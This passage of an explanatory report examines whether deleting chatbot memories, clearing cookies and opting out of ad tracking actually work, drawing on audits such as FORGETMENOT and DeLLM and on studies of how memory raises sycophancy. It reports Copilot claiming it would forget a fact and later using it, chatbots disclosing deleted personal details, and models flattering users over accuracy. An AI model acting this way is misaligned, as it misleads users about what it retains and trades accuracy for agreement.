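Most memories stayed close to what the user had written. A language model compared each one with the user's whole history and rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else's party. Deleting a mistaken memory should give the system a more accurate picture of the user, as should deleting an interest that a feed inferred from a video watched by accident. But memories that users never asked for are harder to delete, because users may not know they exist.

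These were the older kind of saved memory. Dreaming relies even less on explicit requests, so the share of memories that users ask for has probably fallen since.

### What the controls do, according to the companies

Users of ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, have to delete chats and saved facts separately, but the two services keep deleted data for different periods.

| What the user does | ChatGPT | Gemini |
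|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Saved memories and saved files remain. | The chat leaves the user's activity. If a human reviewer has read it, Google keeps a copy, detached from the account, for up to three years. |
| Deletes a saved fact | ChatGPT stops using the saved fact. Mentions in past chats remain, and OpenAI may keep a log of the fact for up to 30 days. | The fact leaves the list called "Personal context". |
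| Switches memory off | Past chats remain. If the user switches off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what it derived from those chats for deletion within 30 days. | Gemini stops consulting past chats. A separate setting, "Keep Activity", controls whether Google stores new ones in the account. |
| Uses a temporary chat | The chat creates no memories, and OpenAI doesn't train on it. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. | Google doesn't train on the chat and deletes it after 72 hours. |

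OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the retention periods for deleted chats and lists exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for legal or security reasons, or if it has already unlinked the chat from the account. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat, which OpenAI may use for memory and, depending on their settings, for training.

Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, according to *Gemini*, its page on privacy controls. Users can also remove saved facts one at a time (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, and it keeps conversations for up to 72 hours when activity storage is off (Google, 2025), though it may have changed these terms since. It keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, according to the advice site Make Tech Easier. With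 "Keep Activity" off, Google still uses chats to answer the user and to protect its services and the public, sometimes with the help of human reviewers (Google, 2026).

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) report in *FORGETMENOT* that users of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot also have to delete chats and memories in separate places. They add that several providers, including Anthropic and the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, don't make clear in their privacy policies how long they keep memories.

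According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company trains on conversations from free, Plus and Pro accounts by default, but not on those from business and education accounts. Users who have opted out can still supply training data without noticing, because rating an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. Where ChatGPT shows adverts, separate settings control how OpenAI personalises them.

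Some copies also leave the company. When a custom version of ChatGPT passes data to an outside service, how long the data is kept depends on that service's policy. Jarin and colleagues tested a similar route in Gemini, which could send emails on a user's behalf. Memory controls can't delete those emails from the recipient's inbox. In tests with prompts meant to draw out remembered details, Gemini disclosed the detail in question to an outside recipient 31.9% of the time, although nobody had mentioned it in the current conversation.

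### The replies that still say Paris

Deleting a message may leave behind answers that relied on it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, demonstrated this with Gemini in August 2026. The user wrote "I live in Paris" and then asked about a nearby river, whether she could swim there and which museums to visit. She then deleted every message that mentioned Paris by name, including Gemini's reply about the river. The advice against swimming in the Seine stayed, as did a list of museums that began with the Louvre. When she asked Gemini to write a paragraph for a job application naming her preferred city, it named Paris. Ohrimenko ran the test outside France, so Gemini is unlikely to have got the city from the user's real location.

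Asking a chatbot to forget was no more effective in her other examples. The user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and ChatGPT brought it up again in the next exchange. The user also removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information but later referred to it, because the original chat still contained it.

Ohrimenko's definition of deletion starts from the context of each reply, meaning the set of messages that the model received before writing it. A message taints a reply if it was in that reply's context. It also taints the reply indirectly, if it was in the context of an earlier reply that was itself in the context, and so on through any number of steps. To delete a message m completely, the system must remove the whole set of messages that depend on it:

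Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context contained m

Her short example has eight messages, with the user's carrying odd numbers and the chatbot's replies even ones. Message 1 is "I live in Paris" and message 2 acknowledges it. Replies 4 and 8 answer questions that depend on where the user lives, while reply 6 deals with something else. Suppose the chatbot supplies only relevant messages each time:

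| Reply | Messages in its context | Tainted by message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1, 7 | Yes |

No later reply had 2, 4 or 8 in its context, so the search stops there and Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}. A search for messages about living in Paris would have found only 1 and 2.

However, chatbots commonly give the model the whole conversation so far. Message 1 would then be in the context of reply 6 too, and deleting it would mean deleting every reply in the conversation. Giving the model only the most recent messages doesn't solve the problem. If it receives just the last five, the context for reply 8 no longer includes message 1, but it still includes reply 4, which drew on message 1.

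Under this deliberately strict definition, a reply is tainted even if the sentence about Paris had no effect on it. But the definition covers only what the chatbot wrote. If the user later mentions that she runs beside the Seine, that message also reveals her city, and tracing the replies won't find it, because she wrote it herself. Ohrimenko acknowledges this gap. A system could search for related messages by the user, but it might delete too many.

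### Keeping track of where replies came from

Ohrimenko built a prototype called DeLLM that records these dependencies during the conversation. For each new question, it searches the stored messages and supplies at most five that are similar enough in meaning, then records which ones the reply used. When the user deletes something, the system follows the links forward and removes everything that depended on it. The record takes up little space because it adds only a few numbers to each message.

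The short context is essential because otherwise almost everything would depend on almost everything else, but it may leave out a detail the model needs. Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with a chatbot that received the full history, using two small OpenAI models. In 100 conversations of five sessions each, DeLLM was less accurate, scoring 79% against 84% with one model and 69% against 76% with the other. On a longer collection of facts about fictional authors, DeLLM was more accurate, scoring 89% against 68% and 84% against 82%, probably because a few relevant messages are easier to use than hundreds of mostly irrelevant ones.

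DeLLM improved deletion much more. The user told the system ten facts about each of 100 invented people, then asked it to delete one fact about each. With ordinary memory, the two models still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts correctly. With DeLLM, both scored 2.5%, close to the 1% and 1.7% they scored when they hadn't been told any facts. Answers about the remaining facts were as good as before.

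Deleting messages by similarity alone did worse. In a test on 20 of the invented people, it could match DeLLM only by deleting so many messages that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%.

In these experiments the user always specified which message to remove. Real requests are vaguer, and Ohrimenko suggests that the system should list everything it is about to delete, explain why each message is there and ask for confirmation. The list would also let users check the deletion themselves. The same method could extend to summaries like those ChatGPT writes in the background. The system would record which messages went into a summary and, after a deletion, write a new summary from the remaining messages.

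DeLLM works only on stored messages, so it can't remove what a model has already learned from a conversation in training. Retraining the model, or the affected part of it, without the data is the sure way to remove it. Methods that need less computation adjust the weights to cancel the data's estimated influence, but Ohrimenko points to research in which people could still extract the data afterwards. For most users the effect is probably small, because one person's chats make up a tiny part of what a model learns from, and whatever it learns from them affects its answers to everybody.

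### An audit of five chatbots

Jarin and colleagues tested whether commercial chatbots forget when a user deletes everything she can. In June and July 2026 they used free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes such as a birthplace, an illness, a salary and a favourite food, and chose unusual values that a chatbot would be unlikely to produce by chance.

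The researchers gave each account details about its invented person in one of two ways. In some accounts, the user mentioned the details naturally while asking for help with everyday tasks. In others, the user pasted in a text that contained the details and words such as "remember", as a forwarded email might, and then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The researchers tested the accounts with all memory intact, then after deleting the chats, and finally after deleting both the chats and the saved memories. They waited 48 hours for the deletion to take effect.

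Their direct questions asked whether the chatbot remembered a particular attribute and, if so, what it was. They also tried indirect requests and pressure. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the attribute's correct value. The figures before deletion are for saved memory alone, with the chats already gone. The figures after deletion are post-deletion leakage, the share of answers that revealed a fact the user had deleted.

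| | Direct questions, details mentioned naturally: before → after | Direct questions, details pasted in: before → after | Mean post-deletion leakage, all types of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | after: 13.4% | after: 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% | 2.1% |

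When the user had mentioned the details naturally, deleting the saved memories cut ChatGPT's leakage by about a quarter and Claude's by 94%. The full effect of deletion is probably somewhat larger, because the starting figures leave out whatever the chatbots could find in past chats. After deletion, ChatGPT still disclosed that one of the invented people had ulcerative colitis and had been approved for an American work visa. Replika disclosed details of mental health and self-harm.

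### Leaks, guesses and delays

Some of these answers may have been guesses. The audit had no control accounts that had never been given the facts, so it can't show how often a chatbot would guess correctly. The unusual values make a correct guess unlikely for names and illnesses, but much less so for gender, marital status or whether someone drinks. If ten of the 83 attributes had only two likely answers and a chatbot guessed at each of them, it would get about five right, which would produce a leakage of 6%, more than the mean for Claude or Gemini.

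Ohrimenko did include models that had never been told anything, and they correctly answered 1–1.7% of the questions about invented people but 32.5–35% of those about fictional authors. Because the baseline varies so much with the questions, Jarin and colleagues would need one for their own 83. Guessing could account for much of what remained in Claude and Gemini. It is a poor explanation for ChatGPT, which would have had to guess the equivalent of 22 out of 83 attributes correctly, some of them as specific as a bowel disease.

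Delayed deletion is a more serious possibility. OpenAI says it may take up to 30 days to delete chats and information derived from them, and it warns that memory updates take time. A test after 48 hours can't distinguish a system that never deletes a fact from one that deletes it in the third week. Repeating the questions after 31 days would have distinguished them. OpenAI also brought its new memory system to free accounts some weeks after paying American users got it, so the researchers' accounts may have changed systems during the audit. If so, deleting the saved memories might not have cleared the new background summary.

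Gemini's results suggest that something besides deletion affected the figures. The option to delete all of its memories was missing, so the researchers repeated the steps they had used to delete the chats. Leakage was 10.3% in one test and zero in the other, even though both tests followed the same deletion steps. The difference may be due to time or chance.

The study used only two invented people, so chance could have greatly affected the results. The 83 attributes of one person aren't 83 independent tests, because a single surviving chat or summary could reveal dozens of them. After deletion, Copilot's leakage hardly changed in accounts where the user had mentioned the details naturally, but almost vanished where she had pasted them in. There is no obvious reason why deletion would work so differently in the two cases. Perhaps it failed in one or two accounts and worked in the rest, in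 which case the mean of 10.4% would not be typical of any account.

The two people also had unusually eventful lives, which they described to the chatbots in some detail. They used free accounts over two months, during which several of the products changed. The audit is good evidence that deletion failed to take effect within two days in some ChatGPT accounts, and probably in some Copilot and Replika accounts. It can't be used to estimate how likely this is for an ordinary user, and it doesn't establish that deletion works better in Claude than in Gemini.

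### What the memory page leaves out

To delete only a few facts, a user has to find them first. Before any saved memories were deleted, ChatGPT's memory page showed 39.8% of the attributes that users had mentioned naturally. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT what it remembered, it listed 31.3%. When they asked about one attribute at a time, it revealed 71.1%. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the attributes in these accounts, though both answered some of the questions correctly. Claude's page showed as many attributes as its answers revealed. On average across the five chatbots, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page did, or 25 points more when the user had pasted the details in.

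Lucky guesses would inflate this gap too. Still, the gap fits with what OpenAI tells users: the memory summary is a high-level view and may omit details that ChatGPT can use. Someone who checks every line of the summary and removes whatever she dislikes therefore corrects only part of what ChatGPT holds about her, much like the Instagram user who can edit only some of her interests.

A chatbot's failure to reveal a fact is also weak evidence that the fact was deleted. In one of the audit's examples, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when asked directly, then revealed it when asked indirectly. A chatbot may withhold a fact because its makers trained it to be careful with personal information, so data may remain even when measured leakage is zero.

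If a user wants to escape a chatbot's influence, it matters more whether a fact still affects the chatbot's advice than whether the chatbot can recite it. Suppose the woman with the bad knee deletes every mention of it, but a copy survives. When she asks for an exercise plan, the chatbot may give her gentler exercises than it would give a stranger, without mentioning her knee. This would not count as a failure in Ohrimenko's experiments or the audit, because both test for answers that reveal the fact. To detect it, researchers would have to make the same request many times from a new account and compare those plans with hers. A ChatGPT user can try a rough version of this test by asking the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", but answers vary enough between attempts that a single pair proves little.

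## Do ad opt-outs and cleared cookies stop tracking and targeting?

A chatbot's memory of a user is stored in her account with one company, but advertising data about her is spread across many. Most of these companies identify her browser or phone without knowing her name, and they add to its record each time they recognise it.

### How advertisers recognise a returning person

When the woman from the earlier example opens a news site, her browser fetches the article from the publisher and fetches adverts, images and scripts from other companies. Any of these companies can store a cookie with a random number in her browser and read the number back when she visits another site that uses its code. The company can then tell what she reads from the list of pages where it read the number, even though the number doesn't include her name.

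No company has code on every site, so companies match the ID numbers they assign to users. In cookie syncing, company A redirects a user's browser to company B and includes its own ID for the user, say 4711, in the web address. B reads its own cookie and learns that A's 4711 is B's 8052. The two companies can then combine their data on the user. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (Liu, Iqbal and Saxena, 2022) cites earlier research that found trackers exchanging cookies with as many as 118 other companies.

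Cookies are only one way of recognising someone:

| Means of recognition | What the company reads | What the user can do about it | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | A number stored in the browser | Clear or block cookies | The record filed under the old number |
| Login | An email address or account name | Sign out, or use a different address for each service | The account and its history |
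| Advertising identifier | A number that a phone gives to its apps | Reset it, or refuse apps access to it | Anything the apps know from a login |
| Browser fingerprint | A combination of details, such as screen size, time zone and browser version, that few other browsers share | Use a browser that disguises these details | Cookies and logins |
| Matching between companies | A number or address that appears in two companies' records | Opt out, and rely on the companies to comply | Matches the companies have already made |

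Whichever of these steps a user takes, a company needs only one surviving means of recognition to find its old record of her again.

### Clearing cookies, then logging in

Suppose company A has filed two years of the woman's reading about fitness under the number 4711. She then clears her cookies. When she opens her next page, A finds no cookie and gives her browser a new number, 9023. A still has the record for 4711 but can't tell that 9023 is the same browser, so for now it has to choose adverts based on the page she is reading and her rough location.

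On Wednesday she signs in to an online shop where she has had an account since January. The shop sends A a scrambled version of her email address, a code that is always the same for the same address. A received that code with 4711 in January and now receives it with 9023, so it joins the two records and can go back to showing her protein powder. Clearing her cookies has worked for a day, but it might have worked for much longer if she had never signed in to anything or if the shop hadn't shared the code.

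Clearing cookies can also undo an opt-out. Websites usually record a visitor's refusal in a cookie of their own, as Liu, Iqbal and Saxena found for all four of the consent tools they tested. Without that cookie, a site has no record of her refusal. In the European Union, it has to ask again before it processes her data. California's law lets companies collect and sell data until a person objects, so a site there may resume selling hers until she opts out again.

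On Android phones, Meta and the Russian company Yandex could identify people in the browser without a new login there. *Bridges to Self*, a paper about this technique, describes how both companies' apps communicated with the browser on the same phone. According to PPC Land (2025), apps such as Facebook and Instagram listened for messages on fixed local ports, which are connection points inside the phone. When a user opened a website containing the Meta Pixel, a script that Meta supplies to site owners, the script sent the number in its cookie to the app. The app was linked to the user's account, so Meta could connect even a newly created cookie to that account.

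According to *Bridges to Self*, the technique worked even when users cleared their cookies, browsed in Incognito mode, reset their advertising identifier or hid their internet address with a VPN. Someone who checked her browser after clearing it would have found no old cookies and concluded that she had started afresh. The scripts also started sending data before visitors accepted the cookie banner.

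Meta and Yandex both stopped the tracking on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings. Goodin (2025) reported in *Meta and Yandex are de-anonymizing Android users' web browsing identifiers* that Google said it was investigating. In a statement carried by Android Authority (2025), one of the two companies said it had reviewed the concerns and was removing the feature from its apps. Browser makers have since added protections. Public exposure ended the tracking within hours, after the controls available to users had failed to stop it.

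### What a changed fingerprint does to the adverts

Many websites collect the details that make up a browser's fingerprint, but some do so to catch bots and fraud. *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* (Liu, Dani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether advertisers use fingerprints too, by changing a browser's fingerprint and observing how the advertising changed.

The researchers relied on header bidding, a kind of auction in which advertisers bid for space on a page while it loads. On some sites the bids pass through the visitor's browser, where researchers can read them. Advertisers tend to bid more for someone they know something about. The researchers had an automated browser visit websites about computers to build the profile of someone interested in them, then visit sites where the bids were visible, sometimes with its real fingerprint and sometimes with a false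 one. They also counted request chains, in which one company passes the browser on to another, and noted which chains carried shared data.

| | Real fingerprint | False fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies kept: request chains | 36,446 and 37,929 (two runs) | 6,345 |
| Cookies kept: chains with data sharing | 888 and 895 | 421 |
| Cookies kept: mean bid | 0.51 and 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Cookies kept: median bid | 0.25 and 0.23 | 0.19 |
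| Cookies removed: request chains | 9,796 | 9,606 |
| Cookies removed: chains with data sharing | 624 | 632 |
| Cookies removed: mean bid | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Cookies removed: median bid | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Liu, Dani and colleagues conclude that advertisers use fingerprints for tracking and targeting. But the large fall in chains, from about 37,000 to 6,345, occurred in a browser that kept its old cookies while appearing to have become a different machine overnight. Fraud detectors look for this kind of change, so ad companies may have cut the browser off as suspected fraud.

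The lower half of the table is more relevant to a person who has cleared her cookies, and the differences there are much smaller. Changing the fingerprint reduced the chains by 2% and left data sharing about the same. The median bid fell, as expected if advertisers no longer recognised the browser, but the mean rose. Advertisers may also pay different amounts to reach different kinds of device.

The counts also varied a lot between runs. The researchers compared the runs without cookies with a further run that kept the cookies and used the real fingerprint. That run had only 11,242 chains, less than a third of the number in the first two runs. Some of the fall to 6,345 could therefore come from other differences between runs.

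The researchers also looked for websites that used a fingerprint to restore a deleted cookie. They found 378 candidates, but manual inspection could not establish that fingerprinting was responsible. The study is reasonable evidence that a fingerprint affects the advertising a browser receives, but weaker evidence that it brings back an old profile after someone clears her cookies. A direct test would use many browsers to visit pages on an unusual topic, clear all their cookies, change the fingerprints of half, and check whether adverts on that topic returned mainly to the other half.

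### Testing opt-outs with advertisers' bids

Do Not Track was an early browser signal that told websites the user did not want to be tracked, but it had no legal force. In an earlier survey cited by Liu, Iqbal and Saxena, only 7% of websites mentioned it in their privacy policies, and most of those said they ignored it. The main privacy laws in Europe and California, the GDPR and the CCPA, gave refusals legal force. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* tested whether advertisers respected these refusals, again using bids as evidence.

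The researchers created 16 browser profiles with different interests, such as health, games or shopping, by having each visit the top 50 websites in its category. A seventeenth profile stayed empty as a control. They ran one full set from Frankfurt and another from northern California. Each profile then went to 352 websites whose ad auctions were visible and that used one of four common consent tools. It refused consent on the first visit and returned eight times to collect bids.

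Every profile visited the same sites, so page content couldn't explain a difference in bids. If advertisers had ignored the profiles' interests after the refusal, they should have bid about as much for the health profile as for the empty control profile. On sites that used the consent tool Cookiebot, all 16 profiles attracted higher bids than the control in Frankfurt, and 15 did in California. Liu, Iqbal and Saxena concluded that advertisers often kept using and sharing the data of people who had opted out. They found an opt-out page run by the advertising industry about equally ineffective.

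The Cookiebot result comes from only 12 websites. All 16 profiles drew higher bids than the empty profile, but the researchers used only one empty profile for comparison. If it happened to draw low bids, all the others would look high. Using several empty profiles would have made the test much stronger.

Results also differed between tools. When the profiles refused through a tool called Didomi in California, advertisers' bids did change significantly. The researchers also checked one website per tool by hand, counting requests to outside companies after a visitor made a choice and reloaded the page. The Cookiebot site made 537 requests after consent and 112 after refusal, and the Didomi site made 645 and 208. On the other two sites the choice made little difference (159 and 171 with OneTrust, 90 and 83 with Quantcast). So pressing "Reject" can stop much of the tracking on one site and almost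 none on another, and visitors can't easily tell which has happened.

### The Global Privacy Control

Refusing tracking on each site separately is tedious, and clearing cookies erases the refusals. The Global Privacy Control (GPC) avoids both problems. Once a user switches it on, her browser sends every website she visits a signal not to sell or share her data. According to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), four American states (California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey) required businesses to respect the signal by November 2025. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 after California accused it of ignoring GPC.

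In March 2026 webXray, a privacy company led by a former Google engineer, tested how well the opt-out signal works in California. It scanned 7,587 popular websites with the signal on and off, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). PPC Land reports that the scan used a Californian home internet address. With the signal on, 55% of the sites still set advertising cookies. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that the audit found 194 advertising services that ignored the signal.

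In an audit, Google's advertising code behaved as if the user had not opted out in 86% of page loads, Meta's in 69% and Microsoft's in 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech platforms continue tracking users who opt out, audit finds*. All three companies disputed the audit, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*.

Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that WebXray has a commercial interest in finding violations, because it sells its tool to lawyers who sue over them. More importantly, a cookie doesn't prove a violation. Californians have a right to stop the sale and sharing of their data, and a company could in principle set a cookie, note the opt-out and pass nothing on. The 55% therefore doesn't measure how many sites broke the law. The other 45% didn't necessarily all obey the signal,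 since some may never set advertising cookies for anyone.

*PrivAudit* (2026), a more recent audit of websites under the same law, states that cookies alone do not amount to a sale. It treats them as a reason to investigate, because sharing data between sites usually starts with a cookie from an outside company. Its results still broadly agree with webXray's. Websites that claimed to honour the GPC often kept setting targeting cookies when it was on. Even among 394 sites with complete and readable privacy policies, 172 (43.7%) set at least five targeting cookies on a first visit.

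The audits strongly suggest that switching on GPC doesn't reliably stop tracking, but they don't show how much it changes the adverts people see. Researchers could test this by repeating the bidding experiment with the signal on and off to see whether advertisers still act on what they know.

### Controls that made a difference

A control is more likely to work when the company that offers it also runs the system it changes. In 2015 Datta, Tschantz and Datta used a tool called AdFisher to run automated browsers and compare the adverts Google showed them. Browsers that had visited dating sites received fewer dating adverts after they removed dating from the interests on Google's settings page. Google has since rebuilt its advertising systems, so the result doesn't describe the current ones, but it shows that editing a profile can change what a person sees. The researchers also found that visiting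 sites about substance abuse changed a browser's adverts without adding an interest to the settings page that could be removed.

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. An app that is refused can't read the phone's advertising identifier. In their 2022 paper *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. The block on the identifier worked, which made individuals harder to track. But the apps contained about as many tracking components as before, and nine obtained a substitute identifier that a company's server computed from details of the phone.

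Apple could enforce the first part because its own software provides the identifier. Apple can also forbid apps to build a substitute, but to enforce that rule it has to detect the apps that break it. The prompt also doesn't limit what a company learns inside its own app, where the user has usually signed in.

### Adverts in chatbots

A chatbot doesn't need to track users across the web to target adverts, because they tell it what they want. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by 21 October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. They appear on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to adverts, so someone who asks about recipes may see an advert for meal kits (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI says that adverts don't affect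 ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see the chats.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out what users can change under "Ads controls" in the settings:

- "Past chats and memory" stops ChatGPT from using earlier conversations and saved facts to choose adverts.
- "Personalize ads" also stops it from using the history of adverts the user has seen and the topics it has linked to her. The current conversation still counts.
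- "Delete ads data" clears that history and those topics, though OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove them from its servers. It doesn't touch the chats, so with personalisation on, the same interests could presumably come back.
- "Change plan to go ad-free" removes adverts. On the Free plan the user pays for this with fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

ChatGPT shows no adverts to Plus and Pro subscribers or in temporary chats. At first, OpenAI did not offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It plans to ask users before personalising adverts in places where it does not yet do so, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

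OpenAI shares identifiers with marketing partners to promote ChatGPT elsewhere. Turning off adverts inside ChatGPT doesn't opt users out of this, but they can opt out separately under "Marketing Privacy" in the data controls.

Meta gives users less choice. Since 16 December 2025 it has used conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to select adverts and posts on its platforms in most regions. *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (Meta, 2025) gives the example that a chat about hiking can lead to adverts for boots. Users can adjust the results in Ads Preferences, but they can't opt out of this use of their chats and can avoid it only by not talking to Meta AI (Fortune, 2025). However, Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive topics to show adverts. Chats on WhatsApp also don't affect Facebook or Instagram unless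 the user has linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

According to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in 2026, won't supply the same data for targeted advertising, because Meta hopes to earn a fee from the purchases Muse makes. Not all of Muse's privacy protections apply to Meta AI in the company's other apps, so a user has to know which of the two assistants she is talking to. An agent whose maker earns money when she buys something may also influence her without an advertising profile.

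Google does not use chats in the Gemini app to show adverts, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (updated October 2026), so for now there is nothing to turn off. But a Google executive said in the spring that the company was open to adverts in the app (Android Authority, 2026), and Google promises to tell users clearly if it starts using their chats for adverts. When Gemini works with another service, such as YouTube, that service may save the activity under its own rules. Google also shows adverts in its search engine's AI answers. Users can turn off ad personalisation across Google's services in My Ad Center, but they will still see adverts.

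### Less tracking is not the same as less influence

Even if every company obeys and none can recognise the woman any more, she still sees adverts. Companies now choose them by context, meaning the page she is reading or the question she has just asked. Two years of videos gave her an interest in fitness, so she keeps opening articles about training, which attract adverts for supplements. In the terms of the earlier model, advertisers have lost S₁, but her habits, P₁, lead her back to the same products. In a chatbot, the context can reveal more than any cookie, because a person who asks how to lose ten kilos by June has told it what she wants and when.

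Facebook has for years shown no adverts to a random 0.5% of its users, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to test whether adverts make Facebook worse for the people who see them. They asked 53,083 users, some with adverts and some without, how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a while. Some of the offers to pay them were real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

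The two groups valued Facebook about equally. In the 2024 working paper, the median valuation was $31.95 a month, and the sample was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore rule out that adverts reduced Facebook's value to the typical user by more than a tenth. They suggest that people hardly mind the adverts, or that useful ones make up for the annoying ones. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, the only company that could have run the experiment.

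This result is precise, but it might not be what an opted-out user wants to know. An advert may persuade someone to buy a powder she doesn't need without changing her opinion of Facebook. The experiment also compared adverts with no adverts, while an opt-out replaces personalised adverts with other ones, which could be worse for her. Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Mustri, Acquisti and others on how poorly targeted adverts can expose people to irrelevant or more expensive products.

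Frik, Haviland and Acquisti studied purchases in a 2020 laboratory experiment with 212 people who shopped online for real products. Some of them used a blocker that removed adverts chosen by context. It made no significant difference to the prices they paid, the time they spent searching or how satisfied they were with what they bought, though a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect. The participants were also already looking for a product, while much advertising is aimed at people who aren't planning to buy anything. A single session also can't show how years of advertising affect someone's tastes.

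Meta could measure the residual effect of past adverts using Facebook's ad-free group, whose members have gone without the site's adverts for up to nine years. It would switch off adverts for a random group of other users, wait a few months and then compare what the two groups bought. The difference would be the residual effect.

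## How much of an AI system's influence depends on knowing the user?

Even a perfect reset would remove only the influence that depends on stored data. For chatbots, researchers have estimated that share by giving a model information about some users and withholding it for others. Their estimates depend on the kind of influence they measure. Stored data can make a model much more likely to agree with a user, but it seems to make the model only slightly better at changing the user's mind.

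### Memory and agreement

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy gets worse when a model has a record of the user. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges put their everyday questions to the researchers' own chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each.

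The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in a forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no information about the user, then with a student's full two weeks of conversation, and then with a memory profile, a summary of the student compiled from those conversations.

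| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

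With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change, so memory doesn't necessarily raise the rate. The exact percentages are less certain than the large differences, because another model, GPT-4o, did the classifying and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The researchers built the profiles themselves, and commercial memory systems may work differently.

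Much of the increase in sycophancy doesn't seem to depend on what the model knows about the user. As a control, Jain and colleagues gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, with no details about any user. These raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, not much less than the students' own conversations did. How well the model understood a student's personality made no significant difference in the two models the researchers checked. They suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with each memory profile may matter more than the profile's contents.

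*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the questions on which a user profile led to sycophantic answers and counted how many of the test's invented users triggered them. At least three quarters of the users did so for 57.8% of these questions, and a quarter or fewer did so for only 5.5%. Having a profile seems to make a model more agreeable, whoever the profile describes.

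Switching memory off removes both the profile and the instruction, so it hardly matters to someone who does this which of them causes the flattery. It matters more to someone who edits her memories. If she deletes an old job and corrects an error about her diet, the chatbot's information about her will be more accurate, but its answers will probably flatter her about as much as before.

Newer models still show the effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that placing a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect was weaker in long contexts. The profiles were synthetic and the test was designed to stress the models, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

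How a system stores memories also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested whether models gave wrong answers that matched a misconception the user had expressed in earlier, generated conversations. Models with a memory system did so more often than models given the old conversations directly, and much of the increase arose when the system extracted memories from the chats. This may be because a short note keeps the user's belief but omits the chatbot's correction.

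Jain and colleagues found one effect that did require knowing the user. They asked two models to explain policies on ten political topics, and students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved closer to the student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Deleting the conversations should remove this effect until the student gives the model new clues.

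### Memories that intrude where they don't belong

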